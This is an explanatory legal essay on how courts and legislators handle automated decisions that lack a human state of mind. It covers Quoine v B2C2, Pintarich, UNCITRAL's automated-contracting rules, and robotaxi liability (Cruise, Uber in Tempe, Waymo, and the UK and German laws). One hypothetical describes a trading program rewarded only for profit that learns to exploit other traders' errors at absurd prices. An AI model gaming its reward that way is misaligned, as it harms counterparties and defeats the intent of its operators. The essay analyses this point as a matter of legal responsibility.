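Some legal rules depend on what a person knew, intended or concluded. A court may cancel a sale if the seller knew that the buyer had misread the price, and a tax official may cancel the interest on a late bill after concluding that this would be fair. When a program acts with no human in the loop, no person is thinking about the decision as it is made, so a court has to look elsewhere for the required state of mind or decide the case without one.

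Courts in Singapore and Australia have dealt with this problem quite differently. In each case, an organisation's computer system produced a result that the organisation did not want to honour. The Singapore company lost, but the Australian tax office won.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on automated trading is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange where users swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell so that other users can always find someone to trade with. One of its officers estimated that Quoine did about 98% of the market-making. Its Quoter program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders.

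On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several important systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter. The Quoter lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It should have sent an alert, but that alert was turned off. Over the next six days, trades used up the existing orders and few new ones replaced them.

Two users, the trading firm Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. To repay it they would have to buy ether with bitcoin, so the exchange's software continually calculated how much bitcoin they would need at the prices on offer. At the normal price of about 0.04 bitcoin, for example, someone who owed 100 ether would need about 4 bitcoin. If the only remaining offers were at 10 bitcoin, they would need 1,000. On the night of 19 April, the software flagged that Pulsar and Tomita might be unable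 to repay their loans. Without contacting them, it began buying ether on their behalf at the best price available.

The best price available came from B2C2, an English company that also traded by program. Its program normally worked out prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of it, had realised that the program would fail if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price. He first set this at a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin per ether and finally to 10. The fallback price was a set parameter, like the speed of a cleaning robot. Boonen chose it months before the program applied it while he was asleep.

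B2C2's program sold about 309.25 ether in 13 trades, at either 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether. B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoin, when the normal price would have brought in only 12.4. The exchange's software had not checked whether the borrowers could pay, and it spent some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine had warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but had not given users enough notice for the warning to become part of the contract.

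B2C2 won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019). The trial judge declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much since the trades, and left the amount of damages for a later hearing. The appeal judges ruled by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract, but they rejected the trial judge's further finding that it had held the bitcoin on trust.

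### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which applies when one party has made a mistake and the other knows it. If a seller types 0.04 instead of 4.00, a buyer who notices the error can't accept the offer and then hold the seller to that price.

Singapore has two versions of the rule. At common law, a contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. Equity, a more flexible body of rules that courts developed to prevent injustice, can apply without actual knowledge if a reasonable person would have known of the mistake and the party behaved unconscionably.

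Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the majority examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. If only knowledge at the time of the trades counted, a company that traded by program could never know of anyone's mistake and could keep every windfall. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen, when he wrote it, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

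Later knowledge counts too, up to the moment of the contract. If a programmer or operator discovers the other side's mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it, a court can take that into account. A cleaning contractor who has seen a hazard in the logs for ten weeks is in a similar position.

The evidence favoured Boonen. The trial judge had accepted that the fallback price was mainly meant to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought trades at that price were unlikely, and he had not considered borrowers like Pulsar. To foresee what happened, he would have had to predict the password error, the shrinking supply of orders and the forced purchases. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that his choice was opportunistic but not sinister. His email did not help Quoine, because it showed only what he thought after the contracts were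 made.

The majority also held that nobody had been mistaken about a term of the contracts. Pulsar had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but both sides' programs had run as intended and produced the prices. At common law, Quoine would therefore have lost even if Boonen had known of Pulsar's mistake. The judges left open whether equity covers a mistake about the surrounding circumstances.

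One weakness of this test is that it may reward a lack of curiosity. Boonen was protected partly because he had not thought in detail about who would pay 10 bitcoin for an ether. If he had concluded that only a breakdown could produce such a buyer, Quoine would have had a much stronger case. The majority's test does cover what a programmer ought to have realised, but in equity Quoine would still have had to prove unconscionable conduct.

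### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a British judge sitting on the Singapore court, would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader who knew the state of the market would have thought on seeing them. Such a trader would have recognised a major error at once, as Boonen did the next morning. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them should not have to accept whatever an obvious breakdown produces.

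He thought almost nobody could satisfy the majority's test. A programmer would have to foresee the particular breakdown, or believe that every trade at the fallback price, in any market, would be an error. When people make contracts themselves, judges look at the circumstances at the time. For example, a buyer who knows the market will recognise a slip if the seller quotes a price per pound but obviously meant a price per piece. The majority's test leaves out most of this evidence because no human was there to see it.

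The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human meeting that never took place. The traders had chosen to deal in a way that meant nobody would review the terms, and they had not bargained for a chance to do so. The majority added that Quoine could have protected itself with a properly notified cancellation clause. Mance accepted this but pointed out that people could deal with most mistakes by contract, and that courts developed the law of mistake for those who had not done so.

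Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts, but it may be hard to use in fast markets. He would cancel a trade only if doing so did not harm anyone who had since dealt with the bitcoin in good faith. Before Quoine reversed the payments, B2C2's program had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, and with a few more hours it might have sold the rest. Nobody argued that the sales it had made prevented cancellation, so Mance did not have to decide the point.

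The table applies the two approaches to variations on the case. A "yes" in the middle column would not be enough for Quoine to win at common law, because the majority also required a mistake about a term.

| Variation | Majority: did B2C2 have the relevant knowledge? | Mance: should the court set the trades aside? |
|---|---|---|
| Boonen sets the price to keep the program running and sleeps through the breakdown | No | Yes |
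| He sets the price to profit from other people's errors | Yes | Yes |
| He discovers the breakdown beforehand and leaves the program running to profit from it | Yes | Yes |
| A real shortage of ether makes 10 bitcoin a plausible price | No | No |
| A program that learns from experience arrives at 10 bitcoin by itself | Unclear | Yes, if any reasonable trader would see an obvious error |

### If the program had learned its prices

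The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The appeal judges also confined their test to deterministic programs, which they defined as programs that always give the same output for the same input and respond as their programmers chose. A trained neural network can meet the first condition but not the second, because nobody chose the responses it learned. Its developers may also be unable to predict them.

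Suppose B2C2 had trained its program in simulated markets, rewarding it for profit, and the program had learned that absurdly high offers in a nearly empty market occasionally make a very large profit. Nobody at B2C2 would have chosen the price of 10 bitcoin or decided to exploit anyone's errors. If a court considered only what the programmer had in mind, B2C2 would keep the money, and companies in general would be better protected the less they understood their programs.

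A court could avoid this by relying on the other part of the majority's test, which is what people learned before the contract. It could ask what the developers saw in testing and what the operator saw in the logs. If most of the simulated profit came from a few trades at impossible prices, the developers would know roughly as much about other people's mistakes as a programmer who had typed in the price. A court could also ask whether they should have expected this behaviour from a program rewarded only for profit, which is the same kind of reward that leads the box-moving robot to knock over a vase. A simple limit on prices would have prevented the trades.

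The majority's test could therefore survive, but courts would look less at the moment of programming and more at testing and supervision. Companies would also have a reason not to test too closely, unless courts treated a failure to test as knowledge. Mance's approach would not need to change, because a judge can ask whether a trade was obviously an error without knowing how the program arrived at it.

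### Attribution rules for automated contracts

Courts can consider mistakes only if there is a contract. Contracts normally depend on offers and acceptances by people, so a party might argue that two programs cannot form a contract. Legislators have prevented this argument with attribution rules, which treat a machine's act as the act of a named person or organisation.

In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. New York has its own law on electronic signatures. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. An individual can also form a contract with a program, for example by clicking a button that they know will complete a purchase. The official commentary explains that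 the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

Section 14 does not determine whether a contract is fair or what happens after a mistake. Another section lets individuals undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with a program that gave them no chance to correct them. That would not help in a case like *Quoine*, where two programs dealt with each other. An American court would have to apply the ordinary law of mistake and, as in *Quoine*, decide whose knowledge counts.

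UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade law commission, provides a fuller set of rules in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which it adopted in July 2024 and later published with an official guide. The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Its attribution rule, Article 7, has four parts:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. The rules of a trading platform can contain one.
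2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. A person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law determines the consequences, including who is liable.

When several businesses help run one system, it can be difficult to say who "uses" it. The guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. In *Quoine*, these factors would have identified different parties, because the purchases were for Pulsar and Tomita but Quoine designed and controlled the software that made them. The exchange's rules would probably have settled the matter, since the judges read them as creating contracts directly between buyer and seller. Even so, Mance wondered whether Quoine could have had authority to spend bitcoin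 that Pulsar did not own.

UNCITRAL considered adding a rule for determining a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. It left this to judges because legal requirements vary so much between countries. Under Article 10, as under California's AB 316, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking the law merely because it used an automated system.

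The Model Law also includes an optional rule on unexpected actions, Article 8. A party may not rely on the action of the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it, and the party knew or should have known that the other side did not expect it. This is closer to Mance's approach, but it might not have changed the result in *Quoine*. B2C2 could argue that a reasonable trader in its position would also have been asleep. Parties can also agree to exclude Article 8, and B2C2 could argue that the exchange's users did so by accepting that filled orders were irreversible.

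A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. The UN Information Service (2024) reported that more than 100 jurisdictions had enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce. The 2024 Model Law has no comparable record yet, and so far its influence is easier to see in other model texts than in national statutes. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth has a new model law meant to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's more recent work, including the rules on automated contracting. Businesses could also apply similar rules by contract without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard clauses for the European Law Institute (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the institute had not approved them as of May 2026.

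These rules mostly concern businesses that trade with each other. Purchases by AI agents for consumers raise further questions about what the customer authorised.

### A tax letter that nobody had read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a case in which a government official lacked the relevant state of mind. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014, he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest, which it could do if satisfied that certain conditions applied, including special circumstances that made cancellation fair.

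The request went to Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, who discussed it with Pintarich by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Celantano wrote in his notes that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich asked for the arrangement in writing so he could take it to his bank.

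Celantano typed some details into a computer system that had hundreds of letter templates. The system generated a letter and sent it from another location on 8 December, before Celantano had read it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest up to that date. The figure was about $17,000 more than the tax alone. Celantano later could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter.

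Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him money, and he paid the full sum on the due date. The tax office then told him that it was still considering whether to cancel the interest. In May 2015 it refused to cancel most of it and asked for another $344,604.90. After further requests, it agreed to a partial cancellation in May 2016. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the tax office had already cancelled nearly all the interest in December 2014 and could not reverse that decision.

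All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The letter was an outward sign of a conclusion, but nobody had reached that conclusion, because Celantano had agreed to a payment date without deciding to cancel the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much.

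A human was still partly in the loop here, because Celantano started the process and could have read the letter, and the computer's part was fairly simple. But the majority's reasoning could also affect fully automated systems, which have no mental process at all. If every official decision required a mental process, a program's grant of a benefit might not bind the agency, and a person whom the program refused might struggle to identify a decision to challenge. The two judges accepted that their description might not apply to every issue, so later courts have some room to avoid this result.

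They also acknowledged that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare. On appeal, Pintarich tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The judges refused to hear these arguments because he had not raised them at trial, when the tax office could have called evidence to answer them.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

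Justice Kerr would have held the tax office to its letter. He thought the court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had authority to cancel the interest, the request was on his desk, and he had deliberately had the letter sent. Kerr compared him with an official who dictates a letter, then signs a typed version containing an error without checking it. Nobody would deny that such an official had made a decision.

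He also doubted that such mismatches would remain rare. Australian departments already used automated systems for many decisions, and he thought the legal idea of a decision had to change with the technology. Under the majority's approach, an agency could send a letter in its own name and later disown it by giving evidence of what its official had been thinking. Neither the recipient nor a bank that lends money because of the letter can know what the official was thinking.

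Public bodies have a reason for caution that private companies lack, since a clerk's mistake should not easily give away tax revenue. But Kerr noted that the law already let an agency treat some seriously flawed decisions as invalid and make them again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue that the decision was invalid, and claimed instead that there had been no decision. Kerr's test would still have let the tax office argue invalidity, but it would have had to justify the claim.

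### When a statute supplies the decision-maker

Parliament can remove the need to find a mental process by deeming a program's output to be an official's decision. Kerr gave the example of section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 treats decisions made by an authorised computer program as those of the department's secretary, and the Migration Act 1958 does the same for the immigration minister. These attribution rules for government make automated decisions valid even if no official considered the case.

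The Migration Act also lets the minister replace a decision that an authorised program made while malfunctioning, but under this power the new decision must be more favourable to the applicant. The minister therefore cannot use it to take away a benefit that someone gained from the malfunction, and Pintarich had no comparable protection.

A deeming statute might not have helped him anyway. These statutes apply when an agency has arranged for a program to make a certain kind of decision. The tax office used its letter system to notify people of decisions and had not arranged for it to decide whether to cancel interest. To protect someone in his position, a statute would have to bind an agency to the statements its systems issue in its name, at least when recipients reasonably rely on them.

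Australia has been considering broader reform since the Robodebt scandal, in which the government used an unlawful automated calculation to claim debts from people who had received welfare. A royal commission called in 2023 for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, to explain in their privacy policies when programs use personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. This will help people find out that a program was involved, but not whether they can rely on what it sends them.

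### Who carried the risk

Quoine bore the loss from its own system's failure, and it was the company best able to prevent that loss. It had forgotten to update the Quoter, left the alerts off and built software that did not check whether borrowers could pay. It could also easily have protected itself by telling users clearly that it might cancel abnormal trades. The majority, however, decided the case mainly on what Boonen knew, not on these failures.

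In *Pintarich*, the taxpayer bore the loss, although the tax office had chosen the system and its official had not read the letter. The taxpayer could not have inspected the template or asked Celantano what he had concluded. The tax office argued that later account statements should have alerted the taxpayer because they showed interest still building up. This argument has some force, since three statements arrived before he paid, but he also had a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name that gave him a final figure.

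The judges in both cases found that a mental state was missing, with opposite effects. The trades stood because Boonen did not know of a mistake, and the letter had no effect on the interest because Celantano had not reached a conclusion. The difference is partly due to the areas of law. Contract law holds people mainly to what they outwardly agreed, with an exception if the other side knew of a mistake. The Federal Court of Australia was applying a statute that gives a power to an official, and the majority required that the official had used it.

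Applied to the tax letter, the Singapore majority's approach would have required the tax office to show that Pintarich knew or should have known about the error. The account statements would have been its best evidence, and Pintarich might well have won. The Australian majority's approach would have meant that the trades created no contracts, because nobody had reached a conclusion about any of them. Section 14 and the Model Law exclude this rule because automated trading could hardly exist under it.

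*Quoine* gives exchanges good reason to test their alerts and set price limits, whereas *Pintarich* gives Australian agencies less reason to check their automated letters, because they may be able to disown the ones that no official thought about.

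## Driverless taxis: naming a company in the driver's place

Traffic law gives most of its duties to the driver, who must slow down for pedestrians, stop after a collision and pay the fine for an illegal turn. A driverless taxi has nobody in that position. Its passengers cannot steer, and the company's remote staff may learn of a collision only after it has happened. Lawmakers have mostly assigned the driver's duties to a company.

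### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming cars blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

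Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The published report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the report and the analysis into one timeline.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross its lane; the car keeps accelerating |
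| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph; the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
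| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to its video and sound |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after about 20 feet (6 m) |

The car pulled over under a safety rule meant to bring it to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. The rule makes sense after a scrape, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block a fire engine, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise over stranded cars. But the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over with a woman trapped beneath it. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car responded as it was designed to after a side impact, although an error in its map also contributed to the decision to move.

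Another safety rule ended the dragging. The woman's body held the car back until a wheel spun, and the software responded to the slip by slowing the car to a stop. Without that rule, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The important human choice was to let the car move by itself after it hit something it could not identify. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the car should have waited briefly for a remote assistant, even if that meant blocking traffic. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise designed the software, chose the streets and ran the service, so it had no contractor or customer to share responsibility for this choice, as the manufacturer of a cleaning robot might have.

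It is less clear whether Cruise was responsible for the first impact. Cruise stated that its car "unavoidably struck her", and according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. But Koopman points out that, by Exponent's own figures, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact. The stopping-distance formula for the cleaning robot gives a similar answer. At 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 4.2 m to stop, which leaves roughly 2.3 m, or 0.28 seconds, to react.

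Almost no human could react that fast, so a court would probably excuse the delay if it compared the robotaxi with a reasonable driver, but it might not if it compared the robotaxi with what a computer can do. Koopman objects that Exponent switched between these standards, treating the car as superhuman when it accelerated towards a pedestrian and as excusably limited when it failed to stop. The car gained 8 mph while she was in its lane, although California requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down.

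### What Cruise was punished for

The remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, saw the woman on the bonnet and the car pulling over. Twenty minutes later, Cruise's incident team in San Francisco classed the accident as minor. No one said clearly in its crisis channel until 3.45 the next morning that the car had moved with her underneath. A company can hardly explain an accident if its managers don't know what its contractors saw.

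More than 100 Cruise employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company met regulators later that day. City officials saw the full video and discussed it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Cruise blamed this partly on internet problems during the meeting. Journalists saw a video that ended at impact. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

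The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned and it cut 24% of its workforce. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reported that General Motors blamed poor leadership.

The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also investigated, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission, accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. All three penalties were for what Cruise told or failed to tell officials, not for hitting or dragging the woman. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

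### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the Cruise car, it had a human over the loop, a safety driver named Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. A video was streaming on her phone, and she looked up about a second before the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not punish anyone, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

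Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second after recognising a danger, to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. At 40 mph, a car covers about 18 metres in that time. Like Cruise's pullover rule, the delay was a setting that someone had chosen for a sensible reason. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had recently reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

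The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's inattention, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

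Vasquez clearly failed to do her job, but she did not design the software, disable the brakes or decide that one person could monitor the car alone. Under a fairer policy, prosecutors would have examined those decisions too. However, charging a company with a homicide offence usually requires proof that particular senior people were at fault, which is much harder to obtain than video of a driver looking down.

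### Moral crumple zones and tired supervisors

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the last people at the controls, although poor instruments and automation had helped to mislead them.

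The idea explains how blame can end up with someone who had little control, but it does not show that every such operator is innocent. It fits an operator who falls asleep after an hour of uneventful monitoring better than one who watches a television programme, because ordinary effort might not have kept the first operator awake.

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. The British air force wanted the research because radar operators had a similar problem.

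In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. The supervisor gets little practice but has to handle the hardest cases at short notice. This problem gets worse as the machine improves, because a safety driver who hasn't needed to intervene for months has good reason to expect the next shift to be the same.

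A company that relies on safety drivers therefore has to do more than forbid phones. It can shorten shifts, put two people in the car or use a camera to detect when the driver looks away. If it does none of these, an inattentive driver is a foreseeable result of its decisions.

### Whom people blame when both err

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues tested whether ordinary people would blame a human more readily than a machine. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The primary driver normally steered, and the secondary driver could override the primary. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine. One version resembled a self-driving car supervised by a human, and another resembled a human-driven car with an automatic safety system.

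They also used two kinds of accident. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to override them, so both made mistakes. Participants rated how much blame each driver deserved and how far each had caused the death.

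When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This happened whichever was the primary driver, so participants were not just excusing the secondary driver. Awad and colleagues inferred that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

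The result fits the Tempe case, in which the car and Vasquez both failed. But the participants read only a short description, whereas jurors might spend a week hearing engineers explain a one-second braking delay. In experiments published shortly afterwards, Peng Liu and Yong Du found an opposite tendency, with people blaming automation that caused a crash more than a human who caused the same crash. Both findings can be true, because Liu and Du compared crashes with a single culprit, while Awad and colleagues found leniency towards automation when a human was also at fault. A robotaxi company may therefore face harsher judgment once it removes the safety driver.

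### California's notices of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn. The car belonged to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The officers issued no citation because the car had no driver, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025).

Parking tickets don't raise this problem, because they go to the vehicle's owner. San Francisco gave Waymo 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The fines totaled nearly $1 million (Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026)), or roughly $120 a ticket.

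Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when they observe an alleged traffic violation. An officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers, hand it to a company representative or send it to the company. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to forward it, or 24 hours if the officer believes the car put people at risk. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit or have it restricted.

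FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026) says the notices mirror the consequences human drivers face, which overstates their effect. A speeding driver gets a fine and points on their licence. A notice creates a record for the regulator, and the law sets no particular punishment for a company that collects many of them. This could still be a better system, because a $200 fine would not influence Alphabet, but 50 notices for the same illegal turn could show the DMV that every car in the fleet has the same fault.

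Action against a company's permit is the stronger sanction. California's DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending the whole service (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In effect, the regulator can change some of the set parameters itself. Local emergency officials can also do this by sending companies an electronic boundary around a fire or a crime scene. Companies must direct their cars to leave the area within two minutes, and must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds.

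These emergency rules respond to the problem of driverless cars obstructing emergency workers without hitting anything. In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). In October, California adopted a rule that penalises a company whose car blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Thirty minutes is a long delay at a fire, so the rule seems better suited to punishing a company that cannot retrieve a stranded car than to preventing the first delay.

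### Waymo on the freeways

The DMV's most important use of its new powers so far has been against Waymo, which opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Waymo stopped those rides in May 2026 because its cars had driven into closed construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, in which the cars drove past signs closing the ramps.

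Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026)). Then three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and the company's repeated failure to keep its cars out of construction zones, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

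Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets as well. The lack of injuries matters for compensation but much less to a regulator. Waymo had known about the hazard since at least May, had tried to correct it and had returned to the same kind of road. It would struggle to argue that a later injury in a construction zone was unforeseeable, and AB 316 would bar it from arguing that the car had acted by itself.

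### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a responsible company to be named before a self-driving car goes into service. To authorise a vehicle as self-driving, the government must be satisfied that the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a human controlling it or monitoring the road. A company, usually the carmaker or the software developer, must also agree to be the vehicle's authorised self-driving entity, which makes it answerable for how the vehicle drives. A regulator can fine the company, require corrections or withdraw the authorisation.

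The Act then distinguishes between two kinds of journey. In the first, a person sits where they could take control. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge and protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A user who reads a book while the car runs a red light commits no offence. The protection ends if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

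A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so it needs a licensed operator, which must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. A company like Cruise could be both developer and operator if it designed the cars and ran the service. If a taxi firm bought cars from a developer, the developer would answer for a bad lane change and the taxi firm for leaving a broken-down car across a junction.

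Immunity for the user directly addresses the moral crumple zone, but it would probably not have protected Vasquez. Nobody had authorised Uber's prototype as self-driving, so in Britain a safety driver testing such a car would normally still have a driver's duties. The immunity therefore doesn't usually cover testing, when the software is least reliable.

The Act also makes it a crime for the authorised entity or licensed operator to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they require. More serious offences apply in some cases of death or serious injury. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA are close to the conduct Parliament meant to criminalise.

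Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer first compensates people injured when an automated vehicle is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under China's rule on vehicle defects, by contrast, the victim must generally show that there was a defect.

Most of the 2024 Act cannot operate without detailed regulations, which the government planned to complete in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that small commercial pilots could begin in spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

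### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany kept a human role in its 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act. A car without a driver may operate only in an approved area and must have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the automated system and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. If the car meets something its software cannot handle, such as a lorry unloading across a solid white line, it stops, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor the information needed to judge the proposal.

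The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must stop safely instead. This partly reverses the usual arrangement, in which a human can override the machine, because a supervisor watching a screen in another city may not see a cyclist beside the car.

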